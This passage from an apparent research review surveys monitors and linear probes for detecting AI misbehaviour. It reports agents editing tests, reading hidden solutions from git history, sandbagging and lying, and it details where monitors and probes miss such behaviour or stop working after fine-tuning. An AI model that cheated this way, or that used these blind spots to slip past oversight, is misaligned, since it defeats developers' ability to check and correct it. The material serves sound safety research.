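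Storf and colleagues' best combinations from the first round of tuning reached a partial AUROC of 0.853 when selected on Gloom and 0.866 when selected on STRIDE. So a monitor can learn something useful about scheming from entirely fictional transcripts. Most further optimisation either made no difference or lowered the test score. Fixing one kind of error tended to cause another, because an instruction such as "be more suspicious of file deletions" changes the monitor's judgement of every transcript. Tuning on 1,000 ControlArena runs instead of invented ones gave only 0.81, so the artificial data was probably not the main obstacle, although the researchers tried less optimisation on the ControlArena runs.

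These figures may overstate how well the monitors work. The researchers left out the roughly 49% of side-task runs in which the agent did not complete the task, because they couldn't tell whether the agent had failed or had ignored its instructions. The results don't measure how well monitors catch failed attempts. Partial AUROC also averages performance over false-positive rates up to 20%, which is far too high for most uses.

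Accuracy also depended heavily on the environment. In a smaller experiment with Kimi K2.6 as the monitor, the best of the 15 prompts scored 0.99 on BashBench, where agents do command-line work, and on AgentDojo, where they handle email and banking. It scored 0.78 on SHADE-Arena and 0.75 on RogueEval, where agents edit code that controls their own oversight. The researchers dropped 45% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts for being too long, and the score there would probably have been lower if they had kept them.

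Storf and colleagues pool their results over the three acting models. The pooled results show that one monitor can be useful on a mixture of agents from three companies, but not that it works equally well on each. A separate figure for GPT-5 would have been especially informative, because Gemini and Claude models wrote all of the synthetic transcripts.

### One monitor on six reasoning models

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report separate results for each monitored model in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked six open models multiple-choice questions and added a misleading cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They counted switching to the suggested wrong answer as misbehaviour. The monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, read each model's reasoning and answer, with the same prompt throughout.

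The researchers summarised the results with two estimates, both as shares of all answers:

- estimated misses = (1 − flag rate) × share of answers that switched to the cue
- estimated false alarms = flag rate × share of answers that stayed the same

| Watched model | Estimated misses | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 1.2% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 2.8% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 3.6% | 55.1% |
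| Qwen3-4B | 3.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.5% | 58.7% |

The monitor had few misses because it flagged most answers, which makes the low miss rate less impressive. The paper's averages imply that it flagged roughly 80% or more of the answers from every model. In one case, a model noticed that the question's metadata gave C as the answer, decided that the metadata was wrong and kept its own answer, B, but the monitor still flagged it for relying on the metadata.

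The differences between models are also hard to interpret. Larger models within a family kept their original answers more often, which leaves more good answers to flag by mistake even if the monitor behaves identically. The formulas also multiply overall rates and don't account for whether the monitor flagged the answers that had switched, so a monitor that flagged answers at random, equally often, would get the same two figures.

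The same problem affects MoME, the monitor that Yang and colleagues developed to reduce false alarms. MoME works through a checklist of possible misbehaviour and writes a report that quotes its evidence. To train it, the researchers collected reports on Qwen3-4B's reasoning from two other monitors, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano. GPT-4o-mini raised too many alarms and GPT-5-nano raised too few. The researchers found 7,352 cases where one report on a piece of reasoning was right and another was wrong, and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer the right one.

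Yang and colleagues scored monitors from 0 to 100 by the harmonic mean (an average weighted toward the lower value) of 1 − estimated misses and 1 − estimated false alarms. By that formula, a monitor that never raises an alarm would score about 86 on a model that follows a quarter of the cues. They report that the trained MoME scored best on six of the eight types of cue. But its average over all 32 combinations of cue and question set was 83.4, while the same Qwen model with the MoME prompt but no training averaged 84.6. Training lowered scores most on cues that gave the monitored model an answer it wasn't authorised to see.

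The held-out test data came from the same collection as the training data, and the study gives no results for MoME on the other five models' reasoning. The study therefore provides no evidence that a monitor trained on one small model's reasoning works on other models' reasoning.

### The choice of monitor

A monitor's performance depends heavily on the language model inside it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 monitor models on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contains a bad response and a harmless one to the same or nearly the same request. The bad responses include harmful answers, insecure code, answers that follow a misleading cue, and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in a task's scoring).

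Some monitors missed under 10% of the bad responses and others about 70%. Monitors that missed fewer tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), so part of the difference in miss rates comes from how readily each monitor flags a response. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed relatively few bad responses. GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast rarely flagged harmless responses, while two Llama-3.1 models flagged them very often.

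Changing the prompt often moved a monitor along this trade-off without making it much better. The table compares prompting for a verdict alone with prompting for a verdict and quoted evidence.

| Monitor | Recall, verdict only | False-positive rate, verdict only | Recall, with evidence | False-positive rate, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 32% | 75% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 41% | 87% | 53% |
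| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 36% | 93% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 39% | 80% | 36% |

Only Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. The false-positive rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, because many of the benchmark's harmless responses are good answers to requests designed to provoke bad ones. The responses came from several sources, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1, but Yang and colleagues break down their results by monitor and type of misbehaviour, not by the model that wrote the response.

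Some alarms are counted as false only because the labels miss the misbehaviour. In an informal pilot, eight monitors watched Claude Sonnet 4.5 work on 20 programming tasks. Two of them had false-positive rates of 42% and 58%, but their explanations showed that almost all of these alarms were about the agent rewriting the tests its code had to pass, which had not been labelled as misbehaviour. Twenty tasks are too few to rank the monitors, but the pilot shows why developers should read a sample of the alarms before trusting a false-positive rate.

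### Does fine-tuning make a better general monitor?

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with data from a collection of 153,581 examples. Training on insecure code raised its recall on new examples of insecure code from 41% to 100%, with a false-positive rate of 3%, but lowered its recall on specification gaming in code from 51% to 14%. Training on the full collection instead lowered recall on specification gaming to 30%.

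Recall alone makes this look like a clearer failure to generalise than it may be. For a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the paper also gives false-positive rates. Before training, the model flagged 57% of the specification gaming in code and 47% of the harmless responses, which is little better than guessing. After training on insecure code, it flagged only 10% of the gaming and 1% of the harmless responses, so it flagged far less overall but a larger share of its flags were correct. After training on question-answering examples of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it instead flagged 85% of the gaming and 79% of the harmless responses. Neither trained version is a usable monitor, but graded scores, rather than yes-or-no flags, would have shown how much of the change a new threshold could fix.

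Training can easily push a monitor's scores to the extremes. Storf and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on transcripts labelled 1 if benign and 10 if scheming. At the highest learning rate, the monitor soon gave about 87% of new transcripts either a 1 or a 10, and it ranked transcripts less accurately. With gentler training it reached a partial AUROC of 0.907, no better than the best prompt.

Ferrao and Kumar avoided this problem by training on another model's uncertainty. For each of 8,688 agent transcripts, they recorded the probability that a stronger model, Kimi K3, assigned to the answer "harmful". They discarded the transcripts where Kimi K3's verdict contradicted the known label, then trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, to reproduce the probabilities. Compared with training on plain labels, this raised the smaller monitor's average partial AUROC on new benchmarks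 from 0.716 to 0.792, but made almost no difference for the larger one.

The larger monitor, Gleipnir 27B, averaged 0.951 on six control benchmarks not used in its training, compared with 0.942 for the strongest monitor that reasons before answering. Fine-tuned monitors can therefore transfer well to new environments, at least when the misbehaviour also involves an agent pursuing a harmful goal. On reward hacking by other agents, where an agent games a test or score instead of doing the task, Gleipnir 27B caught more cases than other cheap monitors but still missed most of them.

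### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has described

All of these monitors depend on someone having described the misbehaviour, at least in general terms. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) give an example of what such monitors can miss, in which a coding agent used the command "git log" to look up the official solution in a project's history. When they showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked about suspicious behaviour, it described the command as a routine step. After they explained the exploit, it flagged the same action immediately.

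Their tool, Hodoscope, needs no labels or description of misbehaviour. It compares groups of runs, such as different models on the same tasks, and looks for actions that are unusually common in one group. A language model first summarises every action in general terms, such as "run the test suite", so that the same action in two projects gets nearly the same summary. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and computes for each group and each point on the map:

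difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

The tool suggests an order for reviewing a group's actions. It starts with the action where the difference is greatest, then favours actions that have a large difference and are far from those already chosen. A human reads the actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

Zhong and colleagues measured reviewer effort as the number of actions someone would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. The table gives averages over repeated trials.

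| Watched model and benchmark | Share of actions that were bad | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

This 6- to 23-fold reduction applies only to finding the first case. The first 20 actions in Hodoscope's order included 5.6, 1.2 and 1.3 bad ones on average, compared with 3.3, 0.2 and 0.7 in random order. The count also covers only the group known to contain the problem. A reviewer who doesn't know which of 15 models is cheating has to look through several groups and recognise the cheating on sight.

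Hodoscope did find something new. In Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the designers removed from a project, but the designers had left the original code in the project's history. Hodoscope showed that MiniMax-M2.5 was looking it up. After the maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models' scores also fell: GPT-5.2-Codex from 62.5% to 50.0%, MiniMax-M2.1 from 25.0% to 12.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner from 31.2% to 18.8%, and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 18.8% to 6.2%. The scores look like multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. If so, the four smaller drops are two tasks each, and some of them could be due to chance.

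Hodoscope is well suited to comparing a new model with its predecessor because it highlights what the new model does more often, so it is little help in finding faults that both models show equally often. A fault that appears in only one or two runs may also not form a visible cluster.

Developers can add what they find to the prompt of an ordinary text monitor, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues gave four monitors six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 and GPT-4.1's from 0.679 to 0.712, while GPT-5.4-nano's barely changed. For the strongest monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have made it miss other kinds of cheating that it would have caught without them.

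## Does a detector for one kind of misbehaviour catch other kinds?

A monitor can work on every model and still detect only one kind of misbehaviour. For example, a filter for hostile instructions hidden in web pages can screen any agent's inputs, but it won't detect an agent cheating on its tests. A detector based on one model's known faults can be just as narrow. Once Hodoscope had shown that MiniMax-M2.5 was looking up solutions in the project history, a developer could have written a very accurate detector for that behaviour. The detector would have become useless as soon as the maintainers removed the history, even though the model hadn't changed.

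To test whether a detector for one kind of misbehaviour catches other kinds, researchers change only the misbehaviour and keep the model fixed, so that differences between models don't affect the result. Most of these tests concern lying, because there are many datasets of different kinds of lies.

### Probes trained on one kind of lie

One such test used three sets of Llama-3.3-70B transcripts published by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation: dialogues in which the model plays a character who may lie, reports by a trading agent that may be hiding insider trading, and multiple-choice tests on which the model may deliberately do badly (sandbagging). The tester ran the texts through five smaller open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, then trained a linear probe for each model on each set and tested it on the other two. The probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples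 from the same set, but the mean over the 30 tests on a different set was 0.468.

A score well below 0.5 means the probe can tell lies from honest answers but ranks them the wrong way round. Probes trained on the role-playing dialogues scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. At 0.157, an honest answer gets a higher suspicion score than a dishonest one about 84% of the time. Reversing the scores would turn 0.157 into 0.843, but a developer needs labelled examples of the new misbehaviour to know they need reversing. Of the 30 results, 11 were below 0.5, so the mean of 0.468 combines some probes that transferred with others that ranked answers the wrong way round.

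The probes may have learned the datasets' format more than anything about deception. The role-playing set contains free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging set contains multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 within the sandbagging set, which suggests that the probes could rely on an easy shortcut. The small models also hadn't written the texts, and may not have known the answers that the 70-billion-parameter model was withholding.

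The layer matters too. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on the same role-playing data for one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the earlier test. They read activations about halfway through the model, while the earlier test read them about a quarter of the way through. Other training details also differed, but the complete reversal is clearly avoidable for this model and these lies.

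Probes transfer better on a larger model that wrote the lies itself, though still not well. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on six datasets. The probes averaged 0.983 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 cross-dataset scores were below 0.5.

In the hardest of these datasets, the model falsely claims not to know the answers to hazardous questions. A probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.109 on this dataset when reading layer 20 and 0.936 when reading layer 40. Even the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

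A high score on this dataset can also be misleading. Nearly all the lies in it are denials of knowledge, and most of the honest answers aren't, so a rule that flags every denial gets an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. One of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors behaved roughly like this rule, flagging 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest answers in which the model really didn't know.

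### Is there a general signal for lying?

These failures could mean that a model represents each kind of lie separately, in which case no single probe could catch them all. They could also mean that a common signal exists but a probe trained on one kind of lie doesn't find it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation, also on Llama-3.3-70B.

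Ying and colleagues trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did equally badly on a set where the user asks the model to play a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label true statements in that set as lies because the user expects false ones, which is questionable by the usual definition of lying. A probe trained on this set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, presumably because it had partly learned to flag true statements.

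A single linear probe trained on all the kinds of misbehaviour did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so the activations contain a signal that works for every kind tested. This doesn't show that the combined probe would catch a kind missing from its training data.

Al Zami and colleagues tested this more directly by training probes on five datasets and testing them on the sixth. The average score was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Leaving out the hazardous-knowledge questions raised the average to 0.915, so much of the remaining failure was on that one kind of lie. Broad training data therefore helps, and FIBS uses it on a much larger scale, but a probe can still miss an unusual kind of lie.

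### Choosing a probe for each kind of lie

A developer who knows which kind of deception to expect could instead build a probe for it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probe on factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. The model processes each statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model was given. They discard the activations for the last five tokens so that the probe learns the effect of the instruction rather than whether the statement turns out to be true.

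In a generic pair of instructions, one tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Natarajan and colleagues also wrote pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, including white lies, exaggeration, evasion, concealment, forged evidence and lying under pressure. For concealment, one instruction tells the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the other tells it to hide how it knows things. Another 34 pairs express the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words. The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements.

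The probes were tested on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses. Several come from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie. For each dataset, the table shows the AUROC of the generic probe and of the best specific probe.

| Kind of deception | Generic probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
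| Repeating an earlier lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, chosen using separate examples from three of the datasets, averaged 0.721, which was 0.032 higher than the generic probe. Using a different probe for each dataset gained 0.108 over the generic probe.

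The second gain overstates what a user could achieve, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. Suppose 16 probes are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.70, and the choice of test examples randomly shifts each measured score by about 0.04. If the shifts are independent, the highest of the 16 scores will be about 0.77 on average. Picking that probe would seem to gain the user 0.07, but the gain would disappear on new data. The real inflation is probably smaller, because probes tested on the same responses tend to make similar errors. But some of the datasets are small (one has only 54 responses), so chance could still raise the best score considerably.

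To check how much of the gain was luck, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance, so there are real differences between the probes. Choosing a probe this way still requires labelled lies of the kind the developer wants to catch.

The researchers also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception and tested the probe with the matching name on it. The matching probe beat the generic probe in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the best three in only 8. Knowing the type of deception in advance is therefore useful, but choosing a probe by name alone is not a reliable way to find the best one. The new datasets were also relatively easy tests, because the researchers had told the model to deceive in exactly the way the probe was meant to detect.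 Neither check shows that a user could reach the 0.797 average on the original ten datasets.

A developer who doesn't know what to expect could run all 16 probes and raise an alarm if any of them fires, but this would produce more false alarms than a single probe. If each probe flags 1% of honest answers and the probes err independently, together they flag about 15%. The total would be lower for these probes because many of them respond to the same things, but that overlap also means they add less coverage than 16 independent probes would.

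### Text monitors framed for one threat

Text monitors can specialise too, without training, if their instructions direct them to the wrong part of the transcript. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on two threats that researchers usually study separately. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction is in something the agent reads, such as an email. Google's Gemma 4 26B completed all the transcripts, so the agent was largely the same for both threats.

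Two of the monitors, which also used Gemma 4, read the whole conversation up to the current point. One judged whether the content as a whole served a harmful purpose, and the other judged whether the agent's current action was harmful.

| What the monitor judges | AUC on decomposition | AUC on injection |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

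Reframing the monitor lowered its score by 0.008 on the first threat and raised it by 0.464 on the second. With false positives limited to 10%, the action monitor caught 99.7% of the injection cases. The content monitor could not meet that limit, since even its strictest threshold flagged 63% of the harmless runs.

The drop to 0.521 depends on what counts as harmless. In the harmless injection runs, the agent receives the same kind of malicious message but refuses to obey it. The content monitor flags both groups because both contain hostile text. That would be correct if its job were to detect attacks, and it would probably have scored much better if the harmless runs had contained only ordinary emails. But these runs are useful controls for a monitor meant to catch misbehaviour by the agent, because an agent that refuses an attack has done nothing wrong.

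Judging actions doesn't fully solve the problem. Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the decomposition transcripts in which the agent refuses to take what would have been its first harmful step. For most of the ten models they tried as monitors, the action-framed versions still flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals. The Gemma monitor also tended to raise the alarm too early on decomposition attacks, which can interrupt work that is still harmless. At best, its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack in 43% of cases, compared with 95% for injection.

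Probes can likewise detect the situation but miss what the model is about to do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of an unsafe reply and tried to predict from its activations whether the model would continue it. The activations predicted the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). The best probe for the model's next behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained the probe on one subject area and tested it on another, it gave no improvement in five of six cases.

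In another experiment, a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original, but its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply. Both results are reasons not to test a probe on data where all the bad examples come from one setting and all the harmless ones from another. A probe that only detects the setting will do very well on such a test but may fail when the same setting produces both good and bad behaviour.

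### Different forms of cheating

Reward hacking covers many behaviours, from padding an essay to rewriting the program that grades a task. Language models can recognise a fairly wide range of them from a general description. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined examples from six public sources and found that the best of six prompted monitors reached an AUROC of 0.962. The four strongest monitors with results for every source were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two sources of long agent transcripts. The sources also differ in which models wrote the transcripts, so the type of cheating may not explain the gap.

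Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples removed much of this breadth. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on free-form responses, which raised its AUROC on new responses of that type from 0.783 to 0.997 but lowered it on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445. Training on the multiple-choice questions instead gave 0.999 on those and 0.492 on free-form responses. The two sets differ in misbehaviour as well as format, since only the multiple-choice set includes sycophancy. The result is consistent with AutoMonitor-Bench, where training on insecure code made a monitor miss other faults.

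Training on several sources worked better. Quan and colleagues left out one free-form source at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing source. The score improved on five of the six sources but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the sixth, a set of short tasks with an openly exploitable scoring rule. The average still rose from 0.859 to 0.895, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the drop.

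Even within one form of cheating, a monitor can learn too narrow a target. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded Qwen3-8B solving programming problems under prompts that encouraged it to cheat, for example by editing the tests. Some attempts succeeded, and others failed because the code still didn't pass. When the researchers trained monitors on the model's activations and labelled only successful cheating as bad, the monitors scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at detecting attempts, whether successful or not. When they labelled every attempt as bad, the same designs scored between 0.962 and 0.998. The first set of labels had trained the monitors to treat failed cheating as harmless, which would explain the low scores.

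Jiang and colleagues also tested their monitors on forms of cheating left out of training. The monitors scored 0.99 on new kinds of cheating in the solution itself, such as writing in the expected answers, and 0.76 to 0.82 on tampering with the tests. In a different programming environment, one design scored 0.917 and another 0.634. The researchers had preferred the second because it did slightly better on the original data, so performance on familiar cheating was a poor basis for choosing between them.

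### Attempts to build broader probes

Yoo and Skapars tried to remove the parts of a probe's input that are specific to its training data. They took the first 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They then showed a language model the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and had it judge which components expressed a contrast that might apply beyond the training data. Restricting the probe to the 19 most promising components raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider-trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

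Choosing the components with labelled examples of the new lies raised the scores to 0.929 and 0.832. As with the specific deception probes, these higher scores show that a good choice of components exists, but not that a developer could find it in advance. The method still needs testing on other models and other sources of training lies.

Al Zami and colleagues built a probe without training on lies from any of the test sets. They had the model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as the probe. On Llama-3.3-70B, this probe scored 0.916 across the datasets, while probes trained on one kind of lie scored 0.732. The method also beat those probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but did worse on Qwen2.5-72B (0.453 against 0.559). On eight datasets from an outside lie-detection contest, it averaged 0.705, while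 an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions averaged 0.784. The role-playing method is therefore promising for some models, but isn't a reliable replacement for supervised training.

Other results are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.873 for deception probes transferred between prompt formats within a model family, although a new format is a smaller change than a new kind of lie. In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise 18 finer-grained mental processes that occur in various kinds of misbehaviour, instead of training one probe for each kind. Across five misbehaviours, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks unlike their training data, about the same as a strong language-model judge, with few false alarms on ordinary conversations. If misbehaviours share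 such processes, a developer could use the probes to detect a new kind, provided that the processes it involves are among the 18.

A broad detector may still raise more false alarms. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used probes to help train models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A careful reviewer judges the answers that the probe flags as suspicious, and a cheaper reviewer, who is often fooled by lies, judges the rest. They trained some probes on MASK and used them on conversations where an assistant may hide sensitive information from the user.

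After training, the rate of undetected lies was close to the rate with a probe trained on the same kind of conversation. This is partly because a lie counts as undetected only if the probe misses it, which favours probes that flag many answers. On the Qwen models, the MASK probes flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at a setting meant to catch 90% of lies. The careful reviewer would then spend much of the time on honest answers, so the probe would save little effort.

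## Does a monitor keep working after its model is fine-tuned or distilled?

A monitor that covers the right kinds of misbehaviour can still stop working when the developer updates the model. To test for this, researchers keep the texts and labels fixed and change only the model.

Updating a model can't affect a text monitor that screens users' requests. It can affect one that screens the model's replies, but only by changing what the model writes. A frozen probe can fail after an update even on the same text, so most research on updates concerns probes.

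### How a frozen probe fails

Take a probe on two activations with weights w = (1, 0), b = 0 and an alarm threshold of 1. In the original model, bad texts produce activations near (2, 0) and harmless texts near (0, 0), so they score about 2 and 0. Further training could make the probe useless in two ways:

- Drift moves the signal to a different direction. Bad texts now produce (0, 2), and harmless texts still produce (0, 0). The two groups are as far apart as before, but the probe ignores the second activation and gives both a score of 0.
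- Erasure removes the signal. Both groups now produce (0, 0), so no probe on these activations could tell them apart.

Training can also raise all the probe's scores together. This preserves their ranking but pushes harmless texts past the old threshold, so the developer needs a new threshold but not a new probe.

If a probe fails after its model is updated, the developer can check whether the signal has drifted or been erased by running labelled texts through the updated model and training a new probe on the activations. If the new probe works, the signal is still there. If it also fails, the signal is gone, or at least this kind of probe can no longer use it at that layer.

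A probe can lose accuracy for both reasons at once. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Olmo-3-7B prompts that list several names, each with a task, then ask for one name's task. They trained a probe to recover the right task from the model's activations. As the model went through reinforcement learning on programming (training that rewards working code), accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% for the frozen probe and to 79.2% for a probe retrained at each stage.

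Retraining the probe therefore avoided about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing exactly that half to drift and the rest to erasure, because a new probe trained on limited data may miss information that a better one would find. Their task also did not involve misbehaviour.

### Quantisation and fine-tuning compared

The most detailed test of routine updates is Duan's. It used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and probes for four things:

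- harmful requests
- personal information, such as names and addresses
- high-stakes situations, written from synthetic templates
- "refusal-compliance", based on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?")

Despite its name, the last probe classifies the request and doesn't predict whether the model will refuse it.

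Duan trained linear probes on the last token of each prompt, at six layers, with five different subsamples of the training data, then tested the frozen probes on twelve updated versions of each model. Five versions were only quantised. Six were fine-tuned with LoRA on one of three training sets (general instructions, safety behaviour or removing personal information), and each LoRA was tested both as separate matrices and merged into the model's weights. The twelfth used QLoRA to train a safety LoRA on top of a model already quantised to 4 bits.

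A cell is one combination of model, probe target, update, layer and subsample. The design had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, and 2,520 of them ran, because three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Cells that lost at least 0.05 | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
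| Weight-only quantisation (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantised cells had a large drop, compared with more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. One plausible reason is that engineers design quantisation to keep a model's outputs the same, but fine-tune a model to change them.

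The 1,680 fine-tuning cells are weaker evidence than they seem, because merging a LoRA barely changes the model's computations and so the merged cells mostly repeat the separate ones. In effect, the results come from eight trained models, four for each base model. The 43% figure describes these updates well but is only a rough guide to others. When Duan trained the safety LoRA with three different random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, about two-thirds of the typical drop of 0.037.

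The table also uses different training data for QLoRA and LoRA. The QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over all three training sets. The probes for harmful requests got worse mainly after safety training, so the choice of data could explain part of why QLoRA looks worse than LoRA.

### Which probes failed

The damage varied even more between probes than between kinds of fine-tuning. These figures cover all twelve updates, and the changes in recall are medians in percentage points.

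| Target of the probe | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives | Cells that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 | −13.8 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 | −8.7 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 | −6.9 | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 7.9% |

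The last column understates the effect of fine-tuning because a third of the cells are for quantisation, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, therefore, at least 82% of the personal-information cells had a large drop, compared with 8% to 12% of the XSTest cells.

The personal-information probes may have got worse partly because one of the LoRA training sets taught the models to remove personal information. But training on a topic doesn't always spoil the probe for it. The XSTest probes mostly kept working after safety training, which covers the same sort of request.

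For the high-stakes probes, the median loss was only 0.014 in AUC but nearly 12 points in recall at the strict threshold. A developer who looked only at AUC would think the probe was almost unharmed. The recall figures are rough, though. Each test set had at most 300 texts, about half of them harmless, so a false-positive rate of 1% allows only one false alarm.

All of these probes use the prompt. In a smaller check of 12 cells, Duan trained probes on the model's response instead, and they lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for prompt probes. The larger loss is worrying for detecting misbehaviour by the model itself, since the evidence is usually in the response.

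Some of the failures are predictable. Duan trained a predictor on information available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer and the geometry of the original activations. For a family of updates it had not been trained on, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For a model it had not been trained on, it barely beat the averages (0.67 against 0.64). The predictor can therefore help a team decide which probes to retest first, but it isn't reliable enough to justify skipping any.

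### Repairing a probe without labels

Most of the damage was drift, meaning that the signal was still in the model but had moved. In 42 cells where Duan trained new probes on the updated model, the new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. When the signal has only moved, a developer may be able to move it back instead of training a new probe.

The repair starts with ordinary unlabelled texts. The developer runs each one through both the old and the new model, then fits a matrix A that turns the new activations into approximately the old ones. The frozen probe scores the translated activations:

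score = w·(A x_new) + b

In the drift example, A would swap the two activations, so a bad text's (0, 2) would become (2, 0) and the old probe would again score it 2. As a check, Duan also fitted the matrix with the pairs shuffled, so that each text's new activations were paired with another text's old ones. This made the probes much worse, as expected if the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

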